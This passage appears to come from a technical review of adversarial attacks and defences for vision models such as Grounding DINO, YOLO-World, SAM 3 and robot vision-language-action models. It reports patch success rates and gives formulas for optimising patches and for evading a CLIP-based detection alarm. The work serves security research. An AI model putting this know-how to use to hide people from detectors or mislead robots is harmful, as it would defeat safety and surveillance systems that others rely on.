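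An attack can also degrade the outline without affecting the detector. Suppose that, on a set of altered pictures, the detector still finds 70 of 100 dogs, and SAM outlines 60 per cent of dogs well when given correct boxes. If the two models fail independently, 42 dogs are both detected and outlined well. The number would be higher if both models tend to fail on the same dogs, which could happen with small or distant ones. An attack on both models also has to split one perturbation budget between them.

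Jankowski and colleagues tested only the SAM half of such a chain, because they kept Grounding DINO's box fixed during the attack. Wang and colleagues mentioned that SAM is often used in such pipelines, but they attacked SAM 3 on its own. A test of the whole chain would give both models the same altered image and count the objects that are still named correctly and outlined well. It would also show which model is easier to attack. SAM always receives a box here, and box prompts have usually resisted perturbations better than clicks, so attacking the detector may work better.

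### What a camera does to an attack

An attacker must be able to edit the image file to apply a perturbation within 8/255. Outdoors, the attacker would have to adjust the light from every part of the scene by a tiny, exact amount, which isn't feasible. Physical attacks therefore use patches, clothing or objects with patterns strong enough for a camera to record.

Printing and filming change even a strong adversarial pattern before it reaches the detector. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and distance removes detail. If a person 1.7 metres tall fills 340 pixels, a 40-centimetre patch on their chest is 80 pixels wide, or 40 at twice the distance. Turning the patch 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width. Light that is 20 per cent dimmer lowers a colour value of 120 to 96, a change three times the usual perturbation budget. Folds in the fabric, motion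 blur and the camera's processing alter the pattern further.

The usual response is to optimise the patch over many simulated views instead of one:

minimise over patches p the average of L( t(x, p) ) over random changes t

Here t(x, p) is the photograph x with the patch pasted in and then rotated, dimmed or otherwise changed, and L is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, such as the detector's score for "person". This is the same idea as sampling many clicks for SAM. The patch is usually weaker in any one view but works in more of them. How well it works in reality depends on how closely the simulated changes match real ones, and testing that requires a printed patch and a camera.

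### Patches on Grounding DINO and YOLO-World

The newest measurements on open-vocabulary detectors come from *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, October 2026), which computed a separate patch for each of eleven models, using that model's weights. Three are fixed-label detectors, three are open-vocabulary detectors, and five are small language models that accept images and can return bounding boxes. The patch covers the middle of a person and is half as wide as the shorter side of the person's bounding box, so the head and limbs stay visible.

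The word "physical" in the paper's title describes the intended attack, but no patch was printed, and each was pasted into the picture digitally. The patches were limited to smooth patterns in printable colours. The simulated changes were mild, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and brightness shifts of up to 10 per cent, and the patch was always the same size relative to the person.

Covering someone's chest can confuse a detector whatever the pattern, so Liang and colleagues first tried a plain grey square. They count an attack as successful only if the detector finds the person with the grey square but not with the patch. If a detector finds 95 of 100 people with grey squares but misses 57 of those 95 with the patch, the success rate is 57 out of 95, or 60 per cent.

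The table gives these success rates in per cent, for 331 photographs similar to those used to compute the patches and for 999 street scenes recorded from cars. "No box" is the part of the success rate that comes from cases where the detector reported no person at all.

| Detector | Photographs | No box | Street scenes | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (fixed labels) | 78.3 | 72.8 | 86.1 | 81.5 |
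| YOLO26s (fixed labels) | 65.3 | 62.2 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| RT-DETRv2 (fixed labels) | 61.9 | 53.5 | 80.4 | 61.2 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Grounding DINO, tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 62.1 | 8.8 |
| Grounding DINO, base | 54.9 | 29.9 | 40.2 | 1.4 |

Grounding DINO is about as vulnerable as the fixed-label detectors, so accepting text doesn't protect it. YOLO-World does much better than Grounding DINO, the reverse of their order in the tests by Chhipa and colleagues, where Grounding DINO withstood adversarial backgrounds best. The two results are compatible because those backgrounds came from an attack on another model, whereas here each detector is tested with a patch made for it. YOLO-World's result may still overstate its robustness, because every patch had the same training schedule, and a schedule that works well against one architecture can work poorly against another.

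The ranking also depends on the confidence threshold. Liang and colleagues used 0.5 for the fixed-label detectors and 0.3 for the open-vocabulary ones, following common practice, and then varied it:

| Threshold | Grounding DINO, tiny | Grounding DINO, base | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.2 | 29.3 | 22.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.3 | 63.6 | 54.9 | 18.2 |
| 0.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 23.1 |

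At a threshold of 0.1, the patches almost stop working on Grounding DINO. They usually push the person's score below 0.3 but not below 0.1, even though they were optimised to make it as low as possible. RT-DETRv2 still fails 34.7 per cent of the time at 0.1, and YOLO11s fails 67.2 per cent.

An operator can't assume that lowering the threshold solves the problem, because the test counts a detector as correct if any of its boxes covers the person and doesn't penalise extra false boxes. A real system with a threshold of 0.1 might report people all over the street. Without a count of these false boxes, it is unclear whether lowering the threshold is a useful defence.

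On the street scenes, most of Grounding DINO's failures involved a box in the wrong place. For the tiny version, 16.6 of the 62.1 points were boxes around the patch itself and 36.7 were boxes on neither the patch nor the person. Liang and colleagues consider these errors more dangerous than misses because the rest of the system receives a normal-looking box, with nothing to indicate an error. This is plausible for the boxes on the patch, which the attacker evidently caused, but the others are harder to interpret. A busy street may produce a stray "person" box even without a patch. If the patch then hides the real pedestrian from the detector, the failure counts as a misplaced box rather than a miss. The published figures don't show how many stray boxes appeared without the patch.

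Liang and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt only for the language models. The attack on PaliGemma 2 used the prompt "detect all people". The model failed in 55.2 per cent of cases with that prompt, 57.0 per cent with "pedestrians" in place of "people" and 39.2 per cent with "persons". MiniCPM-V's failure rate was 9.2 per cent with the original prompt and higher with every rewording, reaching 42.7 per cent. Rewording the prompt therefore doesn't reliably weaken a patch, although the same test on Grounding DINO might give a different result.

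### Infrared images and robots

Two other patch studies from 2026 include tests with real cameras, but neither attacks an open-vocabulary detector or a promptable segmentation model. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that classify, describe or answer questions about infrared images. Earlier infrared attacks, including clothing that hides a person's heat, mostly targeted ordinary pedestrian detectors.

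In the digital tests, a single pattern succeeded if it made a classifier give a person any of the other 79 COCO labels. It did so on 94.3 per cent of 300 pictures with OpenAI's CLIP, 61.7 per cent with OpenCLIP, 48.0 per cent with EVA-CLIP and 34.3 per cent with Meta-CLIP. In one picture, the classifier called a person a zebra with 92 per cent confidence. Three patterns adapted from older infrared attacks succeeded between 18 and 34 per cent of the time. The pictures were ordinary COCO photographs converted to imitate infrared, not real infrared recordings.

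For the physical test, Hu and colleagues recorded a person wearing a cold patch under their outer clothing, where an ordinary camera can't see it. They filmed indoors and outdoors at distances of 6.2 to 12.6 metres, for about 80 to 90 seconds in each setting. They report that the patch still worked, though with some limitations. This shows that a physical pattern can mislead a model trained to match pictures with text. It is weaker evidence that a detector such as OWL-ViT would miss the person. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the top label, but a detector scores hundreds of regions, and some of them may lie largely outside the patch.

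The other study, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), attacked OpenVLA and Hume, which turn a camera image and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The patch is meant to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, such as the bowl in "put the bowl on the plate", and to push the arm towards sharp changes of direction. The attacker sees only the start of the task and can't change the patch afterwards.

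In simulation, OpenVLA failed in 72 to 90 per cent of attempts, depending on the type of task, when the patch was made using 40 frames. The best of three older attacks reached 53 to 62 per cent. With only ten frames, the patch's range was 33 to 83 per cent. These rates include attempts that would have failed without an attack. The researchers also report lower success on real robots.

The paper describes the shift in attention caused by the patch as a proxy for the model looking for a named object in the wrong place, not as proof of what causes that error. OpenVLA doesn't return a box that would show where it located the object, and part of the attack acts on the movement itself. An attack would have a different target if the robot used Grounding DINO to find the bowl and a separate program to move the arm.

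### Printed patterns and surveillance

The study by Liang and colleagues contains one small, unintended test of printed patterns. Some of its photographs show people in shirts with adversarial patterns that other researchers had made for older detectors. Before Liang and colleagues added their own patches, YOLO-World and both versions of Grounding DINO found the person in all 41 test pictures with these shirts. The digital patches made for each detector then hid the person from the tiny Grounding DINO in 85.4 per cent of cases, from the base version in 58.5 per cent and from YOLO-World in 2.5 per cent.

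Forty-one pictures are too few to prove that such shirts never work. If the shirts fooled a detector 5 per cent of the time, there would still be about a one in eight chance that it would not be fooled in any of the 41 pictures. But the result is a reason not to assume that a pattern known to defeat one detector will defeat a newer one.

To assess claims about surveillance, researchers most need to print a patch computed for Grounding DINO, OWL-ViT, YOLO-World or SAM, wear or mount it, and film it at several distances and angles. Liang and colleagues leave this experiment to future work. Until such results are available, their 55 to 64 per cent for Grounding DINO is best read as an estimate for an attacker who has the model's weights and loses nothing in printing. The same patch would probably do worse when printed, and fine-tuning the system on private pictures would add more uncertainty.

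Surveillance cameras also record many frames of the same person. If a patch hid a person in 62 per cent of frames and each frame were independent, the chance of staying hidden for ten frames would be less than 1 per cent. Pose, light and viewing angle persist for seconds at a time, so real frames are far from independent and the true chance would be higher. A success rate for single photographs doesn't show how long a person can walk through the scene without being detected, which is the useful measure.

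The existing evidence applies even less to military target recognition. Liang and colleagues tested only people, mostly at close or street range. A vehicle seen from the air is much smaller and has a different shape, and the camera may not record visible light. Digital perturbations often affected small objects more severely, but a patch on a distant vehicle would also cover fewer pixels, and we can't reliably tell from the existing results which effect would matter more.

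## Which defences hold up against an attacker who knows about them?

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, holds up best, but the strong results come from detectors with a fixed set of labels. On SAM 2 and SAM 3, the defences researchers have tried restore at most a little more than a quarter of the lost accuracy. With two of the SAM 3 defences, the model does worse on clean input than the undefended model does under attack.

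### Recomputing the attack

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 17 before the model sees the picture. A value of 120 becomes 119. If an attacker who doesn't know about the rounding raises it to 125, it still becomes 119, so the attack has no effect on that value. An attacker who knows about the rounding raises it to 128 instead, which becomes 136, so the defence turns a change of 8 into one of 17.

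Rounding also hides the gradient, because a tiny change in a colour usually leaves the rounded value the same. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the model looks robust. Attackers usually get round this by keeping the rounding when they run the model but ignoring it when they compute the gradient. Adaptive attacks like this have broken many defences that had stopped ready-made attacks. Raj and Arora expected an adaptive attack to also defeat the reworded prompt that nearly stopped their backdoor.

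The two measures that matter for any defence are its accuracy on clean images and its accuracy under the strongest known attack. If a defended model scores 60 under one attack, 45 under a second and 20 under a third, its worst-case accuracy is at most 20. Testing more attacks can lower that figure but not raise it. The drop from clean to attacked accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures, because a model that never outputs anything scores zero on both and so has a drop of zero.

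### Three defences for SAM 3

Wang and colleagues tested two defences for still images against their universal perturbation, Universal Concept Disruption. They recomputed the perturbation only for the retrained model. The table gives averages over their test sets.

| Defence | Mask AP, clean | Mask AP, original attack | Mask AP, recomputed attack | cgF1, clean | cgF1, original attack | cgF1, recomputed attack |
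|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 18.73 | – | 50.32 | 20.49 | – |
| Several paraphrases | 16.55 | 2.03 | – | 12.81 | 4.53 | – |
| Retrained scoring head | 60.62 | 20.84 | 32.28 | 48.90 | 17.21 | 22.71 |

The first defence prompts the model with four phrasings of each request. For "dog", these are "dog", "a photo of dog", "all dog" and "the visible dog". The defence merges overlapping masks and keeps a candidate if its average score over the matching phrases exceeds the threshold. This reduces the drop in AP from 40.7 points to 14.5, but only because the defence itself greatly lowers AP on clean images. Under attack, SAM 3 keeps 12 per cent of its clean AP with the defence and 32 per cent without it.

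The averaging may explain the poor result on clean images. If the four phrases give a dog scores of 0.90, 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, the average is 0.475 and the dog is missed, although two of the phrases found it. SAM 3 was trained on short noun phrases, so it may well give low scores for "all dog". Keeping a candidate that passes under any of the phrases would avoid this loss but would produce more false detections. The test is therefore evidence against this way of merging the answers, and weaker evidence against using paraphrases in general.

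For the second defence, Wang and colleagues froze the image and text encoders and retrained the layers that produce the candidates and the presence score. They trained the model on a mix of clean and perturbed pictures, and it had to give the clean answer for both. The training also included phrases for absent objects, so that the model couldn't succeed by raising every presence score. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but neither did accuracy under the original perturbation, where AP rose by 2 points and cgF1 fell by 3.

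The recomputed attack did less damage than the old one, leaving an AP of 32.28 instead of 20.84. A competent adaptive attack can't be weaker than the attack it replaces, because the attacker can always reuse the old perturbation. The new search must have stopped at a poor solution, perhaps because it ran for only about 200 updates, like the original. Starting from the old perturbation and keeping the better of the two would have prevented this. The figure to use for the defended model is 20.84, and a longer search would probably lower it.

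The retrained layers failed even against the kind of perturbation they had been trained on, which suggests that most of the damage happens in the frozen image encoder, where the later layers can't repair it. This is also further evidence that the presence score isn't SAM 3's main weakness. If the perturbation worked mainly by disrupting the layers that compute that score, retraining them should have helped much more, unless the retraining was too brief.

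The third defence, for video, keeps an object's track only if the object's median score over the last few frames is above the threshold and its mask overlaps enough with the last accepted mask. As before, the attack covers the first frames of a 15-frame clip, and the results are for the clean frames that follow.

| Altered frames | No filter, clean | No filter, attacked | Filter, clean | Filter, attacked |
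|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.45 | 43.45 | 31.44 | 28.90 |
| 7 | 48.26 | 42.95 | 31.41 | 30.86 |
| 14 | 53.94 | 43.58 | 38.32 | 37.21 |

With seven altered frames, the filter shrinks the drop from 5.31 points to 0.55. But in every row, SAM 3 scores higher under attack without the filter than on clean video with it, so an operator would do better to leave the filter off even if every clip were under attack. The filter probably discards many correct tracks of objects that move quickly or pass behind something.

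### Corrupted images and pruned models

*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* includes one test of its attack, AdvPCS, in which images are corrupted with simulated spatter or altered colour saturation before SAM 3 or SAM 3.1 processes them. As corruption increases from none to the strongest of five levels, mIoU on clean SA-Co images falls from about 70 to 40 per cent. On attacked images, it stays below 15 per cent with or without corruption.

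The second change is pruning, which removes some of the model's weights. On DAVIS, pruning up to 60 per cent of the weights reduces mIoU without an attack from about 70 per cent to below 5 per cent, while mIoU under attack stays near zero.

The paper concludes that AdvPCS withstands these defences, but they were unlikely to work. Spatter covers parts of the image and leaves the perturbation in place elsewhere, and pruning doesn't target the weights that an attack exploits. Wang and colleagues left image corruptions out of their own tests because the loss of clean accuracy can make the results meaningless. Better preprocessing might still work against AdvPCS. Even if the corruptions had stopped the attack, that would have proved little, because the researchers didn't recompute AdvPCS with the corruption in place. When Croce and Hein attacked the original SAM, splitting the image into crops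 sometimes restored objects, but only until they adapted the perturbation to cropping.

### Flagging altered images

A system can try to recognise an altered image and raise an alarm instead of correcting it. Two methods from 2026 use CLIP for this, and both leave the protected model unchanged.

In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), Krakover, Levi and colleagues compare each image with ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They measure how similar 200 clean images are to the phrases, find the direction in which those ten similarities vary most, and score a new image by its position along that direction. They report the result as AUC, the chance that a random altered image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

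The average AUC over seven attacks ranged from 85 to 93 per cent, depending on which of four image classifiers the attack targeted. PGD was easy to detect, at 95 per cent or more. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner (CW), which are designed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier, were harder, at 63 to 86 per cent. Krakover and colleagues found that perturbations from these two attacks tend to follow edges in the image, so they look less like noise. The wording of the phrases also matters. "A noisy image" was useless, and the researchers chose their ten phrases by performance on a validation set.

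All seven attacks aimed only at the classifier. An attacker who knows about the alarm can include it in the loss:

L = L_miss + μ · max(a − η, 0)

Here a is the alarm's score, η is the score at which the alarm goes off, and μ is a weighting coefficient. CLIP's weights are public, so the attacker can compute the gradient of both terms. The second term has no effect once the image's score is below η.

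*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests attacks that take its detection method into account. The method compares an image with 70 ordinary phrases about animals, vehicles, food and so on. It condenses the similarities into 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then classifies the pattern as suspicious or not. The table shows AUC in per cent for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder. "Flow" attacks move pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. The two kinds of test had somewhat different set-ups, so the comparison is approximate.

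| Attack | CIFAR-10, alarm ignored | CIFAR-10, alarm included | STL-10, alarm ignored | STL-10, alarm included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9 | 82.4 | 98.0 | 86.0 |
| CW | 99.6 | 78.6 | 98.2 | 81.4 |
| Flow | 99.9 | 76.9 | 99.5 | 84.1 |

The alarm still works better than guessing and the four older methods in the same test, which had average AUCs of 65 to 75 per cent. But with an AUC near 80 per cent, it will either miss many attacks or raise many false alarms.

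False alarms are a problem even at the higher detection rates. When the threshold was set so that 5 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images triggered the alarm, the method caught 93 per cent of ordinary PGD images. Suppose a camera system processes 100,000 images, of which 100 are altered. At those rates, the alarm would catch 93 of the altered images but also go off for 4,995 clean ones, so about 98 per cent of its alarms would be false.

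Neither study tested an open-vocabulary detector or a segmentation model. Both used classification images, which usually show one main subject, and perturbations that can cover the whole image. A patch on one distant person might barely change CLIP's embedding of a busy street scene.

### Retraining 512 numbers

Long and colleagues changed SAM itself, but only slightly. They retrained the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder, which hold about 600,000 of the model's 94 million parameters. To reduce that number further, they wrote each layer's weights as

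W = U P Vᵀ

The columns of U are the input patterns that the layer responds to, and the columns of V are the output patterns it produces. P is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which set how strongly each input pattern drives its output pattern. The defence trains only these 512 values and leaves the patterns fixed.

Suppose a layer has two patterns with strengths of 3 and 0.5, and a perturbation shows up mostly in the second. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.1 shrinks the second pattern's effect to a fifth and leaves the first unchanged. But real objects show up in the second pattern too, so the model also loses some useful detail.

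The training data consisted of attacked images from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, paired with the correct masks. Training ran at 11.5 images a second, compared with 3.3 when adapting all of SAM. The table shows mIoU in per cent before and after retraining. Long and colleagues designed the attack, which targets shared channels, to work for both click and box prompts.

| Images | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Clean clicks, before | Clean clicks, after | Clean boxes, before | Clean boxes, after |
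|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 6.4 | 35.0 | 53.5 | 71.3 | 87.1 | 80.9 |
| COCO | 5.9 | 29.6 | 38.1 | 54.8 | 78.8 | 64.2 |
| SA-1B | 8.1 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 28.7 | 94.0 | 74.0 |

The defence added 20 to 30 points across three attacks and four datasets. It also preserved clean accuracy better than methods that retrain more parameters. LoRA, a common alternative, with 144,000 parameters, did slightly better against two of the attacks on SA-1B but lowered the clean box score there from 94.0 to 58.0.

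Some of the gain may not come from robustness. Click scores on clean images rose by about 17 points on VOC and COCO, probably because the training made SAM more likely to select the whole person after a click on a shirt. That change would also raise scores on attacked images. Retraining the 512 values on clean VOC images and then attacking the resulting model would separate the two effects.

For boxes on SA-1B, the defence lowers accuracy on clean images by 20 points. If its 28-point gain on attacked images also holds for boxes, it raises average accuracy only when more than about 42 per cent of images are under attack. An operator worried about a single disastrous failure might still use it when attacks are rarer.

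For their main results, Long and colleagues tested the retrained model on images made by attacking the original SAM. The scores therefore show how well it resists attacks made for the old model, not attacks recomputed against the new one. An attacker who has the 512 new values can compute gradients through the retrained model as easily as through the original.

Gebremedhin and colleagues adapted a version of this defence to SAM 2.1 and tested it against DistractAttack, their attack on video tracking. They used one perturbation for every frame of a video. The attack lowered the undefended model's tracking quality from 0.836 to 0.420 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defence raised it to 0.515, recovering 23 per cent of the loss. They don't specify in their main results whether they recomputed the perturbation for the defended model. If they didn't, an adaptive attack could erase part of this gain.

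A second defence gives less weight to memories of frames in which the model had low confidence. It raised the score to 0.476 alone and to 0.532 when combined with the first defence, but it leaves confident mistakes at full weight. The main comparison gives no score for the defended model on clean inputs, so it doesn't show whether the defences reduce performance when there is no attack. It also uses the milder of the paper's two attacks. The stronger one, which alters only the first frame, reduced the undefended model's score to 0.076.

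Several trackers built on SAM 2.1 already use more selective memory, and one, DAM4SAM, was designed to handle look-alike objects. Gebremedhin and colleagues attacked five such trackers, using each tracker's own weights to craft the attacks. DAM4SAM resisted the first-frame attack best, but its performance still fell sharply.

### Adversarial training against patches

Full adversarial training makes recomputing the attack part of the training. It looks for weights θ that solve

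min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where f_θ is the detector, y is the correct set of boxes and labels, and L is the detector's error. Each training step first changes the picture to increase the current model's error, then adjusts the model to reduce it. As the model changes, so do the attacks it has to withstand. Long and colleagues, by contrast, trained on a fixed collection of attacked images.

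*PBCAT*, a 2025 conference paper by Li, Zhu and colleagues, uses adversarial training to defend detectors against printed patches and clothing. During training, each object has a 50 per cent chance of getting a patch, placed at random near the object's centre because a fixed position would help the detector predict the box. The method divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where a change would increase the error most. For an object 100 pixels wide and 200 high, the remaining pattern covers about 10 per cent of the box. A faint perturbation of up to 4/255 of the pixel range covers the rest of the picture.

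PBCAT reuses the previous perturbation at each step, because searching for the worst patch from scratch would be slow. It also gets the gradients for the picture and the model from the same calculation. These two shortcuts keep the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training.

The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people at an IoU of 0.5. All the attacks take the defence into account. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are clothing patterns, tested on a computer-generated person in photographed scenes.

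| Defence | Clean photographs | Patch | Clean scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS, which smooths suspicious areas | 95.9 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Jedi, which masks them | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training, faint perturbations only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

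With PBCAT, the detector keeps more than half of its accuracy against clothing that makes the undefended model miss almost everyone, and it loses less than a point on clean photographs. None of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 6.0 against either kind of clothing. LGS even made the ordinary patch more effective.

The faint perturbation was essential. A detector trained on only plain square patches scored 35.4 against the patch attack, slightly below the undefended model, and less than 2 against the clothing. Adding the faint perturbation to the training raised the patch score to 72.8.

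Li and colleagues also ran the detector on four videos of people wearing real adversarial clothing, and it detected the people in most frames. The clothing came from the researchers who developed the two earlier attacks, so this test doesn't cover an attacker who prints a new pattern to fool the PBCAT model.

PBCAT was tested on three detectors, none of which takes text. The closest to Grounding DINO is DN-DETR, a forerunner of DINO, the detector Grounding DINO is based on. PBCAT raised DN-DETR's score from 2.4 to 56.3 against the patch and from 2.8 to 56.8 against AdvCaT, but only from 0.3 to 16.8 against AdvTexture. It might therefore help Grounding DINO, though less evenly across attacks than it helps Faster R-CNN.

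These tests can't show how adversarial training affects an open-vocabulary detector on categories outside the training set. PBCAT trains on COCO's 80 categories, but users of Grounding DINO can ask for anything. The detector might become robust for "person" and "truck" but stay fragile for "forklift", or it might become worse at detecting forklifts even without an attack. Robust SAM gives some reason for concern, since its clean box score fell by 6 points on the dataset it was trained on and by 20 on SA-1B. A fair test would be to train the detector on some categories and attack it on others.

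### Guarantees

None of these defence studies applies full adversarial training to Grounding DINO, OWL-ViT, SAM 2 or SAM 3. The closest attempts retrain a small part of SAM 2.1 or SAM 3. The studies also give none of these models a certified guarantee, which is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change the output. Such a proof would hold even against adaptive attacks, as long as they stayed within that budget.

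Li and colleagues note that certified methods for ordinary detectors work only for very small perturbations and are slow. One approach adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes the median of the resulting boxes. With 1,000 copies, even YOLO-World, which processes 52 images a second, would take about 19 seconds per picture.

OWL-ViT might make a guarantee easier because its region vectors don't depend on the prompt. If region and word vectors are scaled to length 1, and someone proves that no allowed perturbation can move a region's vector by more than 0.04, then the region's match with any word can change by at most 0.04. If the region over a truck matches "truck" at 0.30 and the threshold is 0.25, the detector will still find the truck under any allowed perturbation. The same bound applies to "lorry", "vehicle" and every other phrase. In Grounding DINO, the region vectors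 change with the prompt, so a proof for "truck" wouldn't cover "lorry".
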